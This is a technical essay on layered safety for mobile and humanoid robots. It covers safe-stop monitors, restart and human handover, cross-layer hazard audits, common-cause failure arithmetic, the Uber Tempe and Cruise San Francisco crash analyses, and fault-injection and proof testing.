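Their test cell measures 3 by 1.5 m. A Unitree G1 humanoid carries small cubes between two stations along a conveyor, and a light curtain guards the open side. The stop chain uses certified components as far as the safety PLC. From there, a radio message goes to software on the robot's own computer, which commands the balance controller to bring the robot to a standing halt, rather than to contactors that would cut the motor's power. Neither that computer nor the balance controller is safety-rated, so nobody can calculate a PFHD for the whole stop, and the researchers don't claim one.

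The halt can also go wrong. The robot may topple if it brakes too hard. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to place that foot correctly before it can stand still, so the stopping time depends on when in the step the command arrives.

The whole chain takes at most about 1.27 s, assuming the radio message uses its full 192 ms. Reception on the robot and the halt, neither of which is certified, take up 80% of that time. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.04 m in 1.27 s, which is more than the shorter side of the cell, even before adding the distance a hand can reach through the curtain.

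The robot may also be walking towards the person. Ding and colleagues limit its speed and the positions it may walk to. Their formula for how far the robot advances multiplies its speed by the whole response time, which already includes braking, and then adds the braking distance. It therefore overestimates the advance, which is safer than underestimating it.

To test a lost connection, the researchers switched off the radio access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the cable to it and stopped the safety PLC's processor, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s. The slowest trial exceeded the researchers' worst-case figure of 1.1 s, which is another reason to allow for the full radio timeout.

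Twelve successes are encouraging but can't establish a low failure rate. A robot with a 20% chance of falling at each such stop would have about a 7% chance of staying upright in all 12. The balance controller was also working in every trial. If it fails, no command from the safety PLC can keep the robot upright.

No finished standard covers this case yet. ISO has a committee draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that the committee expects to publish it by mid-2028. The draft excludes potentially explosive environments and dangerous loads such as acids, so even the finished standard may not cover a humanoid carrying a leaking container of flammable liquid.

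Meanwhile, manufacturers have their own ways of dealing with falls. According to Mint, Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid first tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling over. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting the arms on a wheeled base with the battery at the bottom. It is hard to see what legs would add on a flat floor.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

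If stopping sometimes fails, the monitor has to predict whether a stop would succeed from the robot's current state. A Simplex decision module makes the same check on its backup controller, but a humanoid has too many joints and contacts to compute the answer exactly. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate it.

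The group had a G1 robot pick up an object from a conveyor cart, carry it away and put it down. They copied states from this task into a simulator, triggered the emergency stop in each one and recorded whether the robot reached a stable standing pose without a fall or collision. They then concentrated further samples where the network had made the largest errors. With about 40% less data, this approach matched the accuracy of a network trained on evenly spaced samples.

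About 28% of the states in the evenly spaced samples from simulation were unsafe to stop in. In most of these failures, the feet stayed in place but the arms hit something, because the stop routine moved them to a fixed posture without regard to the surroundings. Such a high share suggests that improving the stop routine is more urgent than improving the monitor. Holding the arms still near obstacles might make many of these states safe.

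The monitor's threshold determines which errors it makes:

| Setting in simulation | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Cautious | 96.5% | 88.3% |
| Balanced | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Least cautious | 81.5% | 98.9% |

On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones, so a robot that stopped at every warning would often stop unnecessarily. In simulation, a floor with unusually high friction reduced the share of unsafe states correctly classified from 89% to 75%, because the robot's feet gripped instead of slipping slightly, and the robot tipped over the edges of its feet.

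Accuracy on test data alone can't show that a monitor meets SIL 2, because it can't replace a failure rate for the whole function. Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states is enough, but for machinery, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a robot entered an unsafe state once a minute, a monitor that recognised 99.4% of those states would miss about one every three hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a miss does harm only if the robot has to stop at that moment. Ding and colleagues, in a paper that shares three authors with Sun's (Ding, Cui and Wang), write that such a monitor can reduce the risk but doesn't by itself support a certifiable claim.

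A later system adds a response for when the stop seems likely to fail. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping controller and two networks that estimate whether it will succeed. The robot attempts the stop only if both networks have predicted success for five control steps in a row (0.1 s). Otherwise, the motors only damp the movement of the joints, and the robot sinks to the floor. The networks run continuously, so the decision is available as soon as someone presses the button.

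In simulation, the controller stopped the robot safely in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts that began from unfamiliar human movements. A separate test of the decision rule used movements like those in training. Of 16,161 attempted stops, 797 would have failed, and the rule wrongly approved 31 of these (3.89%). On unfamiliar movements, the rule approved 18.5% of the stops that would have failed in one analysis and 2.8% in another with a second model, so this error rate depends heavily on the model and its settings.

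The rule also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. The robot would have fallen 797 times without the rule and almost three times as often with it, in 31 failed stops and 2,257 damped falls. Because the rule avoids 766 failed stops but adds 2,257 damped falls, it is worthwhile only if a damped fall does less than about a third of the harm of a failed stop. Long and colleagues don't measure the relative harm, and they describe their fall controller as deliberately simple.

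*SafeFall* (Meng, 2025) reports a learned fall controller that reduced peak contact forces by 68.3% and peak joint torques by 78.4%. These reductions limit damage to the robot, but an 80 kg machine can still land on someone in a controlled fall, so people have to keep a distance of at least its height.

Long and colleagues also tested the predictor on a real G1. The robot failed to stop in 28 of 30 attempts during the movement that the predictor had rated most dangerous. But the team didn't record the robot's posture and inferred the falls from the predictor's own output, so the test is partly circular.

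### Vehicles in traffic and aircraft

Road vehicles have a similar difficulty, because braking in the lane can pass the danger on to others. If a car has stopped beyond a bend, and a following driver at 25 m/s (90 km/h) first sees it from 80 m away, reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s², the second car needs 100 m to stop and hits the first at about 14 m/s. Sun and colleagues mention a car that pulls over to the roadside as an example of a minimum-risk condition, a state in which the remaining risk is acceptable. To reach the roadside, the faulty car must still be able to steer, brake and detect other traffic for perhaps 20 s after the alarm.

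An aeroplane can't stop in the air. The Auto GCAS collision-avoidance system on the F-16 ends its recovery in flight and gives control back to the pilot, so someone or something still has to fly the aircraft home. A drone can hover, but only while its battery lasts. If it has three minutes of power left and needs one to land, it has two minutes to find a landing place.

| Machine | State to reach | What must keep working |
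|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot on a level floor | Standing without power | Nothing, once the brakes have closed |
| Humanoid | Standing in balance | Battery, motors, sensors and balance controller, for as long as it stands |
| Car on a fast road | Parked at the roadside | Steering, brakes and perception until it is parked |
| Aircraft | On the ground | Flight controls, power and navigation until it has landed |

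An engineer can use the last column as a checklist, because a fault in anything listed there can both raise the alarm and disable the response. For example, if the car's cameras have failed, the car can't rely on them to find the roadside.

### Restarting

A machine that has reached a safe state can leave it too early. In the humanoid cell, Ding and colleagues latch every stop, so the robot may not move until someone clears the light curtain or releases the emergency-stop button and then acknowledges the stop on a control panel. This follows the rule in machinery standards that releasing an emergency stop must not by itself restart the machine.

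Resetting should only permit a restart, and a separate command should start the movement. The person who resets the warehouse robot must be able to see the whole area around it, because a clear scanner field doesn't prove that nobody is leaning over the raised arm. Automatic restart saves time in busy aisles, but it is acceptable only where nobody outside the scanner's view can be in danger.

The restart procedure should also cancel all of the software's goals, measure the position of the wheels and joints again, and plan a new route from there. The last plan may be minutes old, and an arm movement that the software accepted before the stop may still be active, in which case the arm could complete it as soon as the drives regain power. Ding and colleagues note that an interruption while the robot is handling an object can leave the object in an unknown position. Before the warehouse robot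 continues, it should check whether the container is in the gripper, on the shelf or on the floor.

A restart is also pointless if the cause remains. For example, a robot with worn brakes will pass every check while it stands still. It should keep a lower speed limit until a technician has tested the brakes.

### Handing over to a person

People can interpret situations that no rule covers, but they need time. The tests behind Auto GCAS's 1.5 s limit involved pilots who were watching the ground approach and expected to pull up. Someone who is surprised or busy with another task usually reacts later. A person who notices the danger may also be unable to prevent it. The instructor of the unconscious F-16 student could only call him over the radio.

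If a warehouse operator watches the robot constantly and reacts within 1.5 s, the robot travels 2.25 m before it receives a stop command and 3.45 m before it stops. An operator who first has to open a video image and understand the scene might need 10 s, during which the robot travels 15 m. A person therefore can't stop the robot in time, but can decide what happens after it has stopped.

The number of calls also matters. The detector described earlier, with one false alarm in 10,000 checks, produces 72 false alarms an hour in a fleet of 20 robots. If each takes an operator two minutes, that is 144 minutes of work per hour, enough to occupy more than two people. Robots can wait a long time even when the operator has some spare capacity. In the simplest queueing model, if one operator can handle 30 calls an hour and receives 20, each robot waits four minutes on average. At 27 calls an hour,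 the average wait is 18 minutes.

The robot must remain safe for the whole of that time. If it is holding the leaking container, it should keep hold of it and move away from the heater before calling the operator. It should also tell the operator what triggered the alarm, such as a gas sensor. An operator who receives only a camera image will see an upright container that looks undamaged, and may well clear the alarm and let the robot finish the delivery.

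## Finding the hazards that pass between the layers

An operator who clears the alarm on the leaking container may be the last of several safeguards to let it through, and the others may all have worked as designed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls the general problem "cross-layer non-compositionality", meaning that individually verified components can still form an unsafe system if their assumptions or interfaces don't fit together. Reviewing the layers separately won't find such a mismatch, so somebody has to audit them together for each hazard.

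### An audit in six steps

1. Write each hazard down as a sequence of events, and mark the moment after which no response can prevent the harm.
2. For each layer, name the signal that would change before that moment. If nobody can name one, the layer doesn't cover the hazard.
3. Add up the worst-case delays from the event to the brakes or the gripper, and compare the total with the time available.
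4. Follow the alarm through programs and wires to whatever stops the movement, and note every part that has to work on the way.
5. List what each layer depends on, including sensors, power, clocks, people and assumed numbers such as the braking. Strike out one item at a time and check which layers still work.
6. Find the layers that could give commands at the same moment, and decide which command wins.

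The audit has to cover the robot as staff use it. A drawing won't show that someone has taped over a switch.

### Five hazards against four layers

The table applies the audit to the warehouse robot. It assumes that the software monitors enforce the heartbeat, distance and arm rules, that the backup controller's model contains only distance and speed, and that the anomaly detectors send their alarms to the main computer. The person in the first row is in the open aisle, at a height the scanner covers.

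| Hazard | Software monitors | Backup controller | Safety PLC | Anomaly detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into a person | Detect in time, can brake | Detects in time, can brake | Detects in time, can brake | Detect only on contact, can only report |
| Arm moves while driving | Detect in time, can reject the movement | Doesn't detect | Detects once the arm has left its folded position, can brake | May detect an unusual combination, probably late, can only report |
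| Planning program freezes | Detect in time, can brake | Doesn't detect, but brakes before a wall | Doesn't detect, but brakes for a person | Detect late, when the task falls behind schedule, can only report |
| Worn brakes | Don't detect | Doesn't detect | Detects during a monitored stop, too late for that stop | Detect in time, over many stops, can only report |
| Leaking container beside a heater | Don't detect | Doesn't detect | Doesn't detect | Don't detect |

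The hazard in the fourth row weakens the protection in the first, which looks the safest because three layers can stop the robot. All three rely on the same braking figure of 1.5 m/s².

Suppose the safety PLC has a single protective field of 3.28 m, the distance calculated for a robot at full speed and a person walking towards it. Wear has halved the robot's braking force. When the person enters the field, the PLC responds on time, and the brakes act 0.3 s later. If the person keeps walking, the two collide about 0.84 s after braking begins, with the robot still moving at almost 0.9 m/s. The software monitors and the backup controller can't prevent this, because they would have intervened at a shorter distance. Only the anomaly detector could have detected the wear in time, and the maintenance department may not have read its message yet.

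### A delivery without an alarm

The last row is empty because every check passes during the delivery. The order is valid and the arm is folded, so the software monitors permit the drive. On the way, the backup controller keeps confirming that the robot can still stop. At the heater, the robot slows to below 0.1 m/s, and the safety PLC correctly switches to the short docking field. The anomaly detectors find nothing unusual. Once the wheels stop, the gripper is allowed to open, and the logs show no fault.

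None of the layers has a variable for the leak. A gas sensor would supply one, but it would be cheaper to use the robot's position, which it already tracks, and prevent it from setting anything down within, say, 3 m of a heater. Because the robot can't detect which containers leak, this rule also blocks harmless deliveries, and it fails if someone brings in a portable heater that isn't on the map. Moving the heater out of the robot's area removes the hazard without any monitor.

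Simpler machines can also act on commands that are valid but unintended. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes a demolition robot that crushed its operator against a wall. He was moving the robot's power cable when he bumped his remote control against the machine, and the bump seems to have sent an ordinary command.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose two layers each miss 1 event in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same event in

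0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 case in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses have a cause that disables both layers at once. This happens in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of all events. The other misses, 0.009 for each layer, still coincide only by chance. Together,

0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108,

which is about 1 in 925. If ten people a day step into the robot's path, independent layers would both miss someone about once in three years. With the shared cause, it happens about four times a year.

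In general, if p is the chance that one layer misses an event and β the share of misses with a common cause, both layers miss it with probability βp + ((1 − β)p)². The shared term soon dominates:

| Design, each layer missing 1 in 100 | Every layer misses |
|---|---|
| Two layers, no shared cause | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two layers, a tenth of the misses shared | 1 in 925 |
| Three layers, the same tenth shared by all | 1 in 1,000 |
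| Two layers, a twentieth of the misses shared | 1 in 1,700 |

A third layer with the same weakness adds almost no protection, whereas halving the shared weakness nearly halves the risk. The money for another monitor may therefore be better spent on a different kind of sensor.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software, communication, calibration and power as dependencies that redundant parts can share. On the warehouse robot, an auditor might find the following:

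- Sensor: the software monitor and the safety PLC use the same laser scanner, and both miss a person lying below its beam.
- Clock: the planner's heartbeat and the check on old scanner data use the same system clock. If the clock jumps back, both accept outdated messages.
- Power: one battery supplies everything. This does no harm if the robot only has to stop, because its spring-loaded brakes close without power. It matters if the robot has to carry a container away from a heater.
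- Requirement: two teams program the monitor and the PLC separately, on different hardware, but both take the braking figure from the same data sheet.

The last of these is hard to find by testing components separately, because each component meets its specification. Attackers have also compromised safety controllers, so the list should include every computer from which someone can change the PLC's program.

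Layers can fail together even when they share no parts, because some situations are difficult for all of them. Suppose that 5% of encounters happen in a dim, dusty corner where a camera monitor and a scanner monitor each miss 1 person in 10. Elsewhere each misses 1 in 190, so each monitor's overall average is 1 in 100. Even if the misses are independent within each area, both monitors miss the same person in about 1 of 1,900 encounters, about five times the rate of 1 in 10,000 obtained by multiplying the averages. Almost all of these double misses happen in the corner, so a lamp and a lower speed limit there would improve safety more than a better monitor for the whole building.

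### Alarms that arrive late or nowhere

An anomaly detector may detect that the arm is pressing against someone but have no reliable way to stop the motors. If its alarm is a ROS 2 message that the motion controller has to process, stopping the arm depends on the main computer, the middleware and the controller itself, which may have caused the problem. If any of these fails, the arm can keep pushing even while the dashboard shows a red light.

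Engineers can connect such a detector to an ordinary input of the safety PLC and use its alarms to trigger a stop. The detector doesn't count toward the PFHD calculation because nobody has certified it. It can't weaken the existing safety functions, as long as the PLC never skips a stop because the detector hasn't raised an alarm. But false alarms will also stop the robot, so they must be rare enough for staff to tolerate.

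An alarm can take too long even when its path works. Suppose a camera-based detector has to stop the robot for a person standing in the aisle. The figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The camera records the person | 0.05 s | 0.10 s |
| Perception software identifies a person | 0.08 s | 0.15 s |
| Three suspicious checks in a row | 0.20 s | 0.30 s |
| The message reaches motion control | 0.01 s | 0.05 s |
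| The brakes act | 0.20 s | 0.25 s |
| Total | 0.54 s | 0.85 s |

No stage takes longer than 0.3 s, so five teams could each report meeting a 0.3 s limit. But at 1.5 m/s, the robot typically needs 1.56 m to stop, and 2.03 m in the worst case, rather than the 1.20 m calculated by assuming a total reaction time of 0.3 s.

Much of the difference between the columns comes from data waiting for the next program to start its cycle, as signals do at the safety PLC. The average wait is half a cycle, so a few test runs will usually show delays close to the typical column. To find the worst case, engineers have to add up the cycles on paper or make the programs start at unfavourable moments.

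### Conflicting commands

The safety PLC requests a controlled stop while the warehouse robot is carrying a heavy container high up. To keep the robot from tipping, its backup controller brakes at only 1.0 m/s². The PLC compares the robot's speed with a braking curve for 1.5 m/s² and allows a difference of 0.2 m/s. The difference grows by 0.5 m/s every second, so after 0.4 s the PLC wrongly detects a brake failure and cuts the power. The mechanical brakes close immediately, and the robot may tip over.

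Both rules are sensible, and tests with an empty gripper would never reveal the conflict. To resolve it, the two layers need the same braking curve. Ranking the layers wouldn't be enough, because the PLC should have final authority anyway. For heavy raised loads, the PLC would have to use a deceleration of 1.0 m/s² and a correspondingly longer protective field. If it can't measure the load reliably, the simplest solution is to forbid driving at full speed with the arm raised.

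### Muted layers and outdated thresholds

People mute a layer that interrupts them too often, and the effect on the figures is large. Suppose staff switch off a monitor that misses 1 event in 100 for 5% of the working time. It now misses

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595,

or about 6 in 100. In combination with an independent second layer that also misses 1 in 100, the chance that both miss rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,700. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that people mute the monitor at random times. They are more likely to do it when the aisle is crowded and the robot keeps stopping.

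Designers who expect staff to mute monitors can limit the muting. A muted monitor could switch itself back on after a few minutes, the robot could drive at 0.3 m/s until then, and the log could record each muting. If the log shows that staff mute the same monitor every afternoon, that monitor's rule probably needs changing.

A software update can weaken a layer that it doesn't change. Suppose a monitor brakes at a fixed distance of 1.40 m, which leaves a margin of 0.20 m at 1.5 m/s. A new version of the motion controller raises the top speed to 1.8 m/s. The robot now needs 1.62 m to stop and would hit a standing person at about 0.8 m/s. The monitor still passes all its own tests because its code hasn't changed.

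An improvement to the policy can have the same effect. For example, a detector might raise an alarm at a score of 8 because ordinary runs of the old policy came close to that value. If a smoother policy scores 4 in ordinary runs and 7 in failed ones, the detector will no longer raise an alarm, even when the policy fails. The lack of alarms may then look like proof that the new policy is good.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states that evidence for one configuration can't be assumed valid after a material change. Engineers can store each threshold with the top speed, braking figure and software versions it was derived from, and program the robot not to start if any of these no longer matches.

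### Tempe, March 2018

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV being tested by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains the vehicle's data second by second. Volvo's own warning and braking system was off. The last column shows when it would have acted, according to a simulation by Volvo.

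| Before impact | Uber's software | Operator | Volvo's system, if switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Has been looking down since 6 s before impact | |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Classification switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; no path into the SUV's lane predicted | Looking down | Warning at 2.5 s |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object partly in the lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down | Braking at 1.4 s |
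| 1.2 s | Bicycle fully in the path; emergency recognised; one-second wait begins | Looks up at about 1 s | |
| 0.2 s | Wait ends; alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned | | |
| 0.02 s | | Starts to steer | |

The software detected the woman early and kept tracking her. But whenever it changed its classification of her, it ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. The design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor failures, and a monitor that checked only for those would have found nothing.

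Uber had built the one-second wait into the software because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software suppressed braking while it checked the hazard, and it did not alert the operator, who was supposed to take over.

Removing the wait would not have prevented the collision. At 1.2 s before impact, the SUV was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 m from the point of collision. The software let braking build up by only 5 m/s³, so it needed up to 1.4 s to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². Braking from 1.2 s before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to 30 to 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. (These are rough calculations from the published speeds and ignore the brakes' own delay.) As well as the wait and the slow build-up, a rule limited the response to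 a correct alarm by preventing hard braking if it could only soften a collision and not avoid it.

Volvo's system shut off whenever Uber's software was switched on. According to the NTSB, the two companies gave two reasons: the radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to choose between two braking commands. In simulations of 20 variations of the woman's movement, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. After the crash, Uber resolved both conflicts by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo to set priorities between the braking commands.

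The operator was the remaining safeguard, but the records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip and that she spent 34% of the time in motion looking down. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Five months earlier, Uber had finished moving from two people per vehicle to one. The second person's main job was to record events, but the change still left one fewer person who might notice a hazard, in a system that relied mainly on a human to respond to emergencies.

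Uber later removed the one-second wait and reported no increase in false alarms. At the time it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph, so this doesn't show that the wait was unnecessary at the higher speed.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then moved off again with her trapped underneath. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes for Cruise, which published a redacted version of the analysis with a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports.

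| Time from impact | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A camera records the Nissan hitting her in the next lane | None |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.55 m from the point of impact | None; speed rises slightly |
| −0.25 s | Software detects occupied space ahead | Steering and braking commands |
| 0 s | Collision detector registers an impact and places it on the side | Selects a pull-over instead of an emergency stop |
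| 1.83 s | | Taxi moves off again after a stop of about 0.05 s |
| 3.8 s | Traction control registers a spinning wheel | Taxi keeps moving |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff receive live video and sound | Taxi is already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | Accumulated differences in wheel rotation reveal a problem | Taxi begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | | Taxi stands still |

The taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed. Koopman concludes that an analysis has to look beyond faults to what a correctly working design can't do.

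The collision detector located the impact from the object tracker's last data rather than independently. Just before the impact, the taxi's own body hid all of the woman except her raised leg from the relevant lidar sensors. The tracker's error carried over to the detector, which selected the wrong response. The map also mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software looked for another place to stop even though the taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was supposed to end.

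The taxi finally stopped because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability. This signal didn't depend on lidar or the map. The software still had no information that a person was under the car, and Koopman notes that the pull-over might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel check was a useful independent layer, but it came late. Exponent describes an "immediate stop", but the stop took 3 s, and Cruise describes gradual slowing in one such degraded state.

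Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculates that a brake request 0.78 s before impact would have been just early enough, and says the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman replies that physics didn't rule out a stop. Exponent's own figures support him, at least for a vehicle that treats a collision in the next lane as a reason to brake. The Nissan hit her 2.9 s before the taxi did, which left the taxi about 2.1 s to decide to brake. If the taxi reacted only once she was in its lane, it had no time to spare.

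The remote staff had information that the software lacked. One of them later recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. But the taxi moved off after a twentieth of a second, too soon for any human to object. Koopman argues that the vehicle should have needed the remote staff's approval before moving again. For the warehouse robot, this would mean that any unexplained contact would keep the robot stopped until a person approved a restart, whichever side the detector assigned the contact to.

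Information also passed slowly between people. According to the law firm's report, the first company-wide message that the taxi had dragged the woman went out at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. Cruise had published a press statement at 12:53 a.m. that didn't mention the dragging. A company that learns about an accident so slowly may keep the rest of its fleet running with the same weakness.

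### Factory and humanoid robots

There is much less public evidence on recent robot accidents. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes a Unitree H1 humanoid that thrashed while hanging from a crane in a laboratory. The crane collapsed, and the robot narrowly missed the technicians. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports and gives no cause. An investigator would want to know whether the balance controller assumed the feet were on the ground, and whether anyone could cut the motors' power from outside the robot's reach. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), also based on press reports, records an injury during another test.

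Plant Services' *Tesla targeted by $51 million lawsuit* (2025) reports on a lawsuit from September 2025 over an industrial arm. A technician claims that the FANUC robot knocked him out in July 2023 while he was trying to take it apart at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. No court has yet tested these allegations, but serious injuries from industrial robots are well documented. Manufacturing Dive cites a study of US workplace safety data that found 77 robot-related incidents with 93 injuries between 2015 and 2022, including finger amputations and head fractures.

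All three cases involve people who were testing or dismantling a robot, and none of the five hazards in the warehouse table covers this kind of work. A technician who repairs the warehouse robot's arm may have muted the scanner to get close, removed the switch that shows whether the arm is folded, and unplugged the computer that runs the monitors. An audit needs a separate table for this kind of work, and the main safeguard will probably be a switch that the technician can lock in the off position, along with a way to support the arm once the power is off.

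## Testing the layers and judging the evidence

An audit on paper can establish that three layers should stop the warehouse robot for a person in the aisle, but engineers have to test whether the brakes act within 0.3 s and whether the supervisor program detects a frozen planner. They should run the easiest tests first, because there is no point in timing the stop for a rule that never triggers.

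### Checking the rules on recordings

The first test needs no moving robot. For each hazard on the list, an engineer prepares two recordings of the robot's messages, one of the hazard and one of a similar but harmless event. For the arm hazard, the first recording has the arm unfolding while the robot drives at 1.0 m/s, and the second has it unfolding half a second after the wheels have stopped. The monitor should raise an alarm on the first recording, early enough to help, and stay silent on the second.

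If the monitor raises no alarm on the dangerous recording, it has clearly failed. It is harder to spot when the monitor raises a correct alarm for the wrong reason, such as a gap in the recording rather than the arm. To check for this, the engineer can edit the recorded data so that the arm is folded and leave everything else unchanged. If the monitor was reacting to the arm, the alarm should disappear.

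Nobody can prepare a dangerous recording of the leaking container, because its messages would be identical to those of an ordinary delivery. That is also a bad result, but it is better to discover it before the robot enters service.

### Breaking things on purpose

In fault injection, engineers cause a fault deliberately and observe how the layers respond. Four faults cover much of what can go wrong with the warehouse robot's computers and sensors:

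| Fault | How to cause it | Correct response | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen process | Suspend the planner during a drive | Robot brakes when the heartbeat times out | Robot keeps following the last command |
| Blocked sensor | Cover half of the scanner's window | Robot stops and reports a fault | The covered half counts as free space |
| Lost network | Unplug the access point, then reconnect it and delay every message by 0.2 s | Robot stops if it depends on the link, and rejects old messages | Robot handles the unplugging but accepts the late messages |
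| False position | Shift the position estimate by 2 m | Robot stops because the scan no longer matches the map | Robot sets a container down 2 m from a heater and logs a distance of 4 m |

How an engineer makes the planner fail affects what the test can show. If the engineer kills the planner, the operating system closes its connections, and other programs may detect the failure immediately. A frozen planner keeps its connections open. A robot whose heartbeat doesn't work at all can therefore pass a test in which the engineer only kills processes.

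Engineers also have to test each layer alone. When a dummy on rails crosses the aisle with every layer switched on, the safety PLC stops the robot first because its protective field reaches furthest. A hundred such stops are no evidence that the software monitor works. To test the monitor, they have to shrink the PLC's field temporarily, with somebody holding an emergency stop and nobody else in the aisle.

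The first test runs should be slow. The final ones should be at full speed, with the heaviest permitted load and a busy computer, because faults can also occur under those conditions.

### Timing the stop from outside

The third test measures the whole time from the event to standstill. A separate camera that films the dummy and the wheels at 240 frames a second is accurate to about 4 ms, or 6 mm of travel at full speed. The robot's log isn't suitable because it starts when the software registers the person, which leaves out the time the scanner needed.

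After 30 stops under the same conditions, the next stop still has a 1 in 31 chance of being the longest so far. Engineers need to measure 299 stops to be 95% confident that at most 1 stop in 100 takes longer than the longest one measured. Measurements are therefore better for checking a calculated worst case than for replacing it.

A single stop that exceeds the calculated limit is a bad result, even if the average is within it. Suppose the limit is 1.20 m, and 29 stops take between 1.05 and 1.15 m while one takes 1.27 m. The calculation has left something out, perhaps a program that occasionally waits for another. Engineers should look for the cause before calling the long stop an outlier.

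### Finding hidden failures in service

Some faults have no effect until the faulty part is needed. If the switch that signals a folded arm sticks in the "folded" position, the robot still works normally, but the safety PLC no longer protects against a moving arm. A proof test is a regular test that exposes such faults.

If a part fails in this way λ times per hour on average and technicians test it every T hours, a fault remains hidden for half an interval on average. The part is therefore out of order for a share of about

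λT/2

of the time. With one failure in a million hours, a yearly test gives 0.44% and a monthly test 0.037%. For the switch there is a better option. The arm unfolds about 60 times an hour anyway, so the safety PLC can check each time that the signal changes, which amounts to a test every minute.

To test other functions, a person has to press the emergency stop, place a test object in the protective field or brake from full speed with a known load. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to make safety functions testable by the user where applicable. They must also supply the special equipment needed and, where appropriate, a description of the test.

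When a proof test fails, the protection may have been missing since the last successful test. Besides repairing the part, someone should check what happened in that period and consider testing more often. A test that staff have skipped for months is also a bad result, since nobody can tell whether the function still works.

### Testing again after a change

If engineers record the conditions each test depended on, they can decide which tests to repeat after a change. A new floor coating affects braking, so they repeat the timed stops. A moved shelf can create a blind corner or end up inside a scanner's field. After retraining the learned policy, they replay the old recordings of failures and inject the faults again.

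The task-completion rate alone is a poor way to compare the old policy with the new one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that this rate counts successes achieved through unsafe behaviour the same as safe ones. A new policy that completes 2% more picks by swinging the arm closer to people would look like an improvement.

Engineers should also check that the old tests still challenge the monitors. Suppose a test made the old policy drive too fast round a corner, so that a monitor had to intervene. If the new policy slows down by itself, the robot passes without the monitor intervening, and the engineers need a harder test.

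### What clean trials can show

Suppose a stop fails with probability p, independently each time. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n.

To support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher, a series that long without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty.

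The bound helps compare two fault-injection experiments on real robots. Ding and colleagues cut the connection between a humanoid and its safety controller to test whether the robot would still stop without losing its balance. Jäger and colleagues reversed the steering of a delivery robot to test whether its backup controllers would keep it near its path.

| Experiment | Failures | 95% upper bound |
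|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, lost connection | 0 of 12 | 22% |
| Delivery robot in simulation, look-ahead 0.05 s | 0 of 4,000 | 0.075% |
| Real delivery robot, look-ahead 0.5 s, one backup | 0 of 86 | 3.4% |
| Real delivery robot, look-ahead 0.5 s, two backups | 3 of 43 | 17% |
| Real delivery robot, look-ahead 0.75 s | 0 of 70 | 4.2% |

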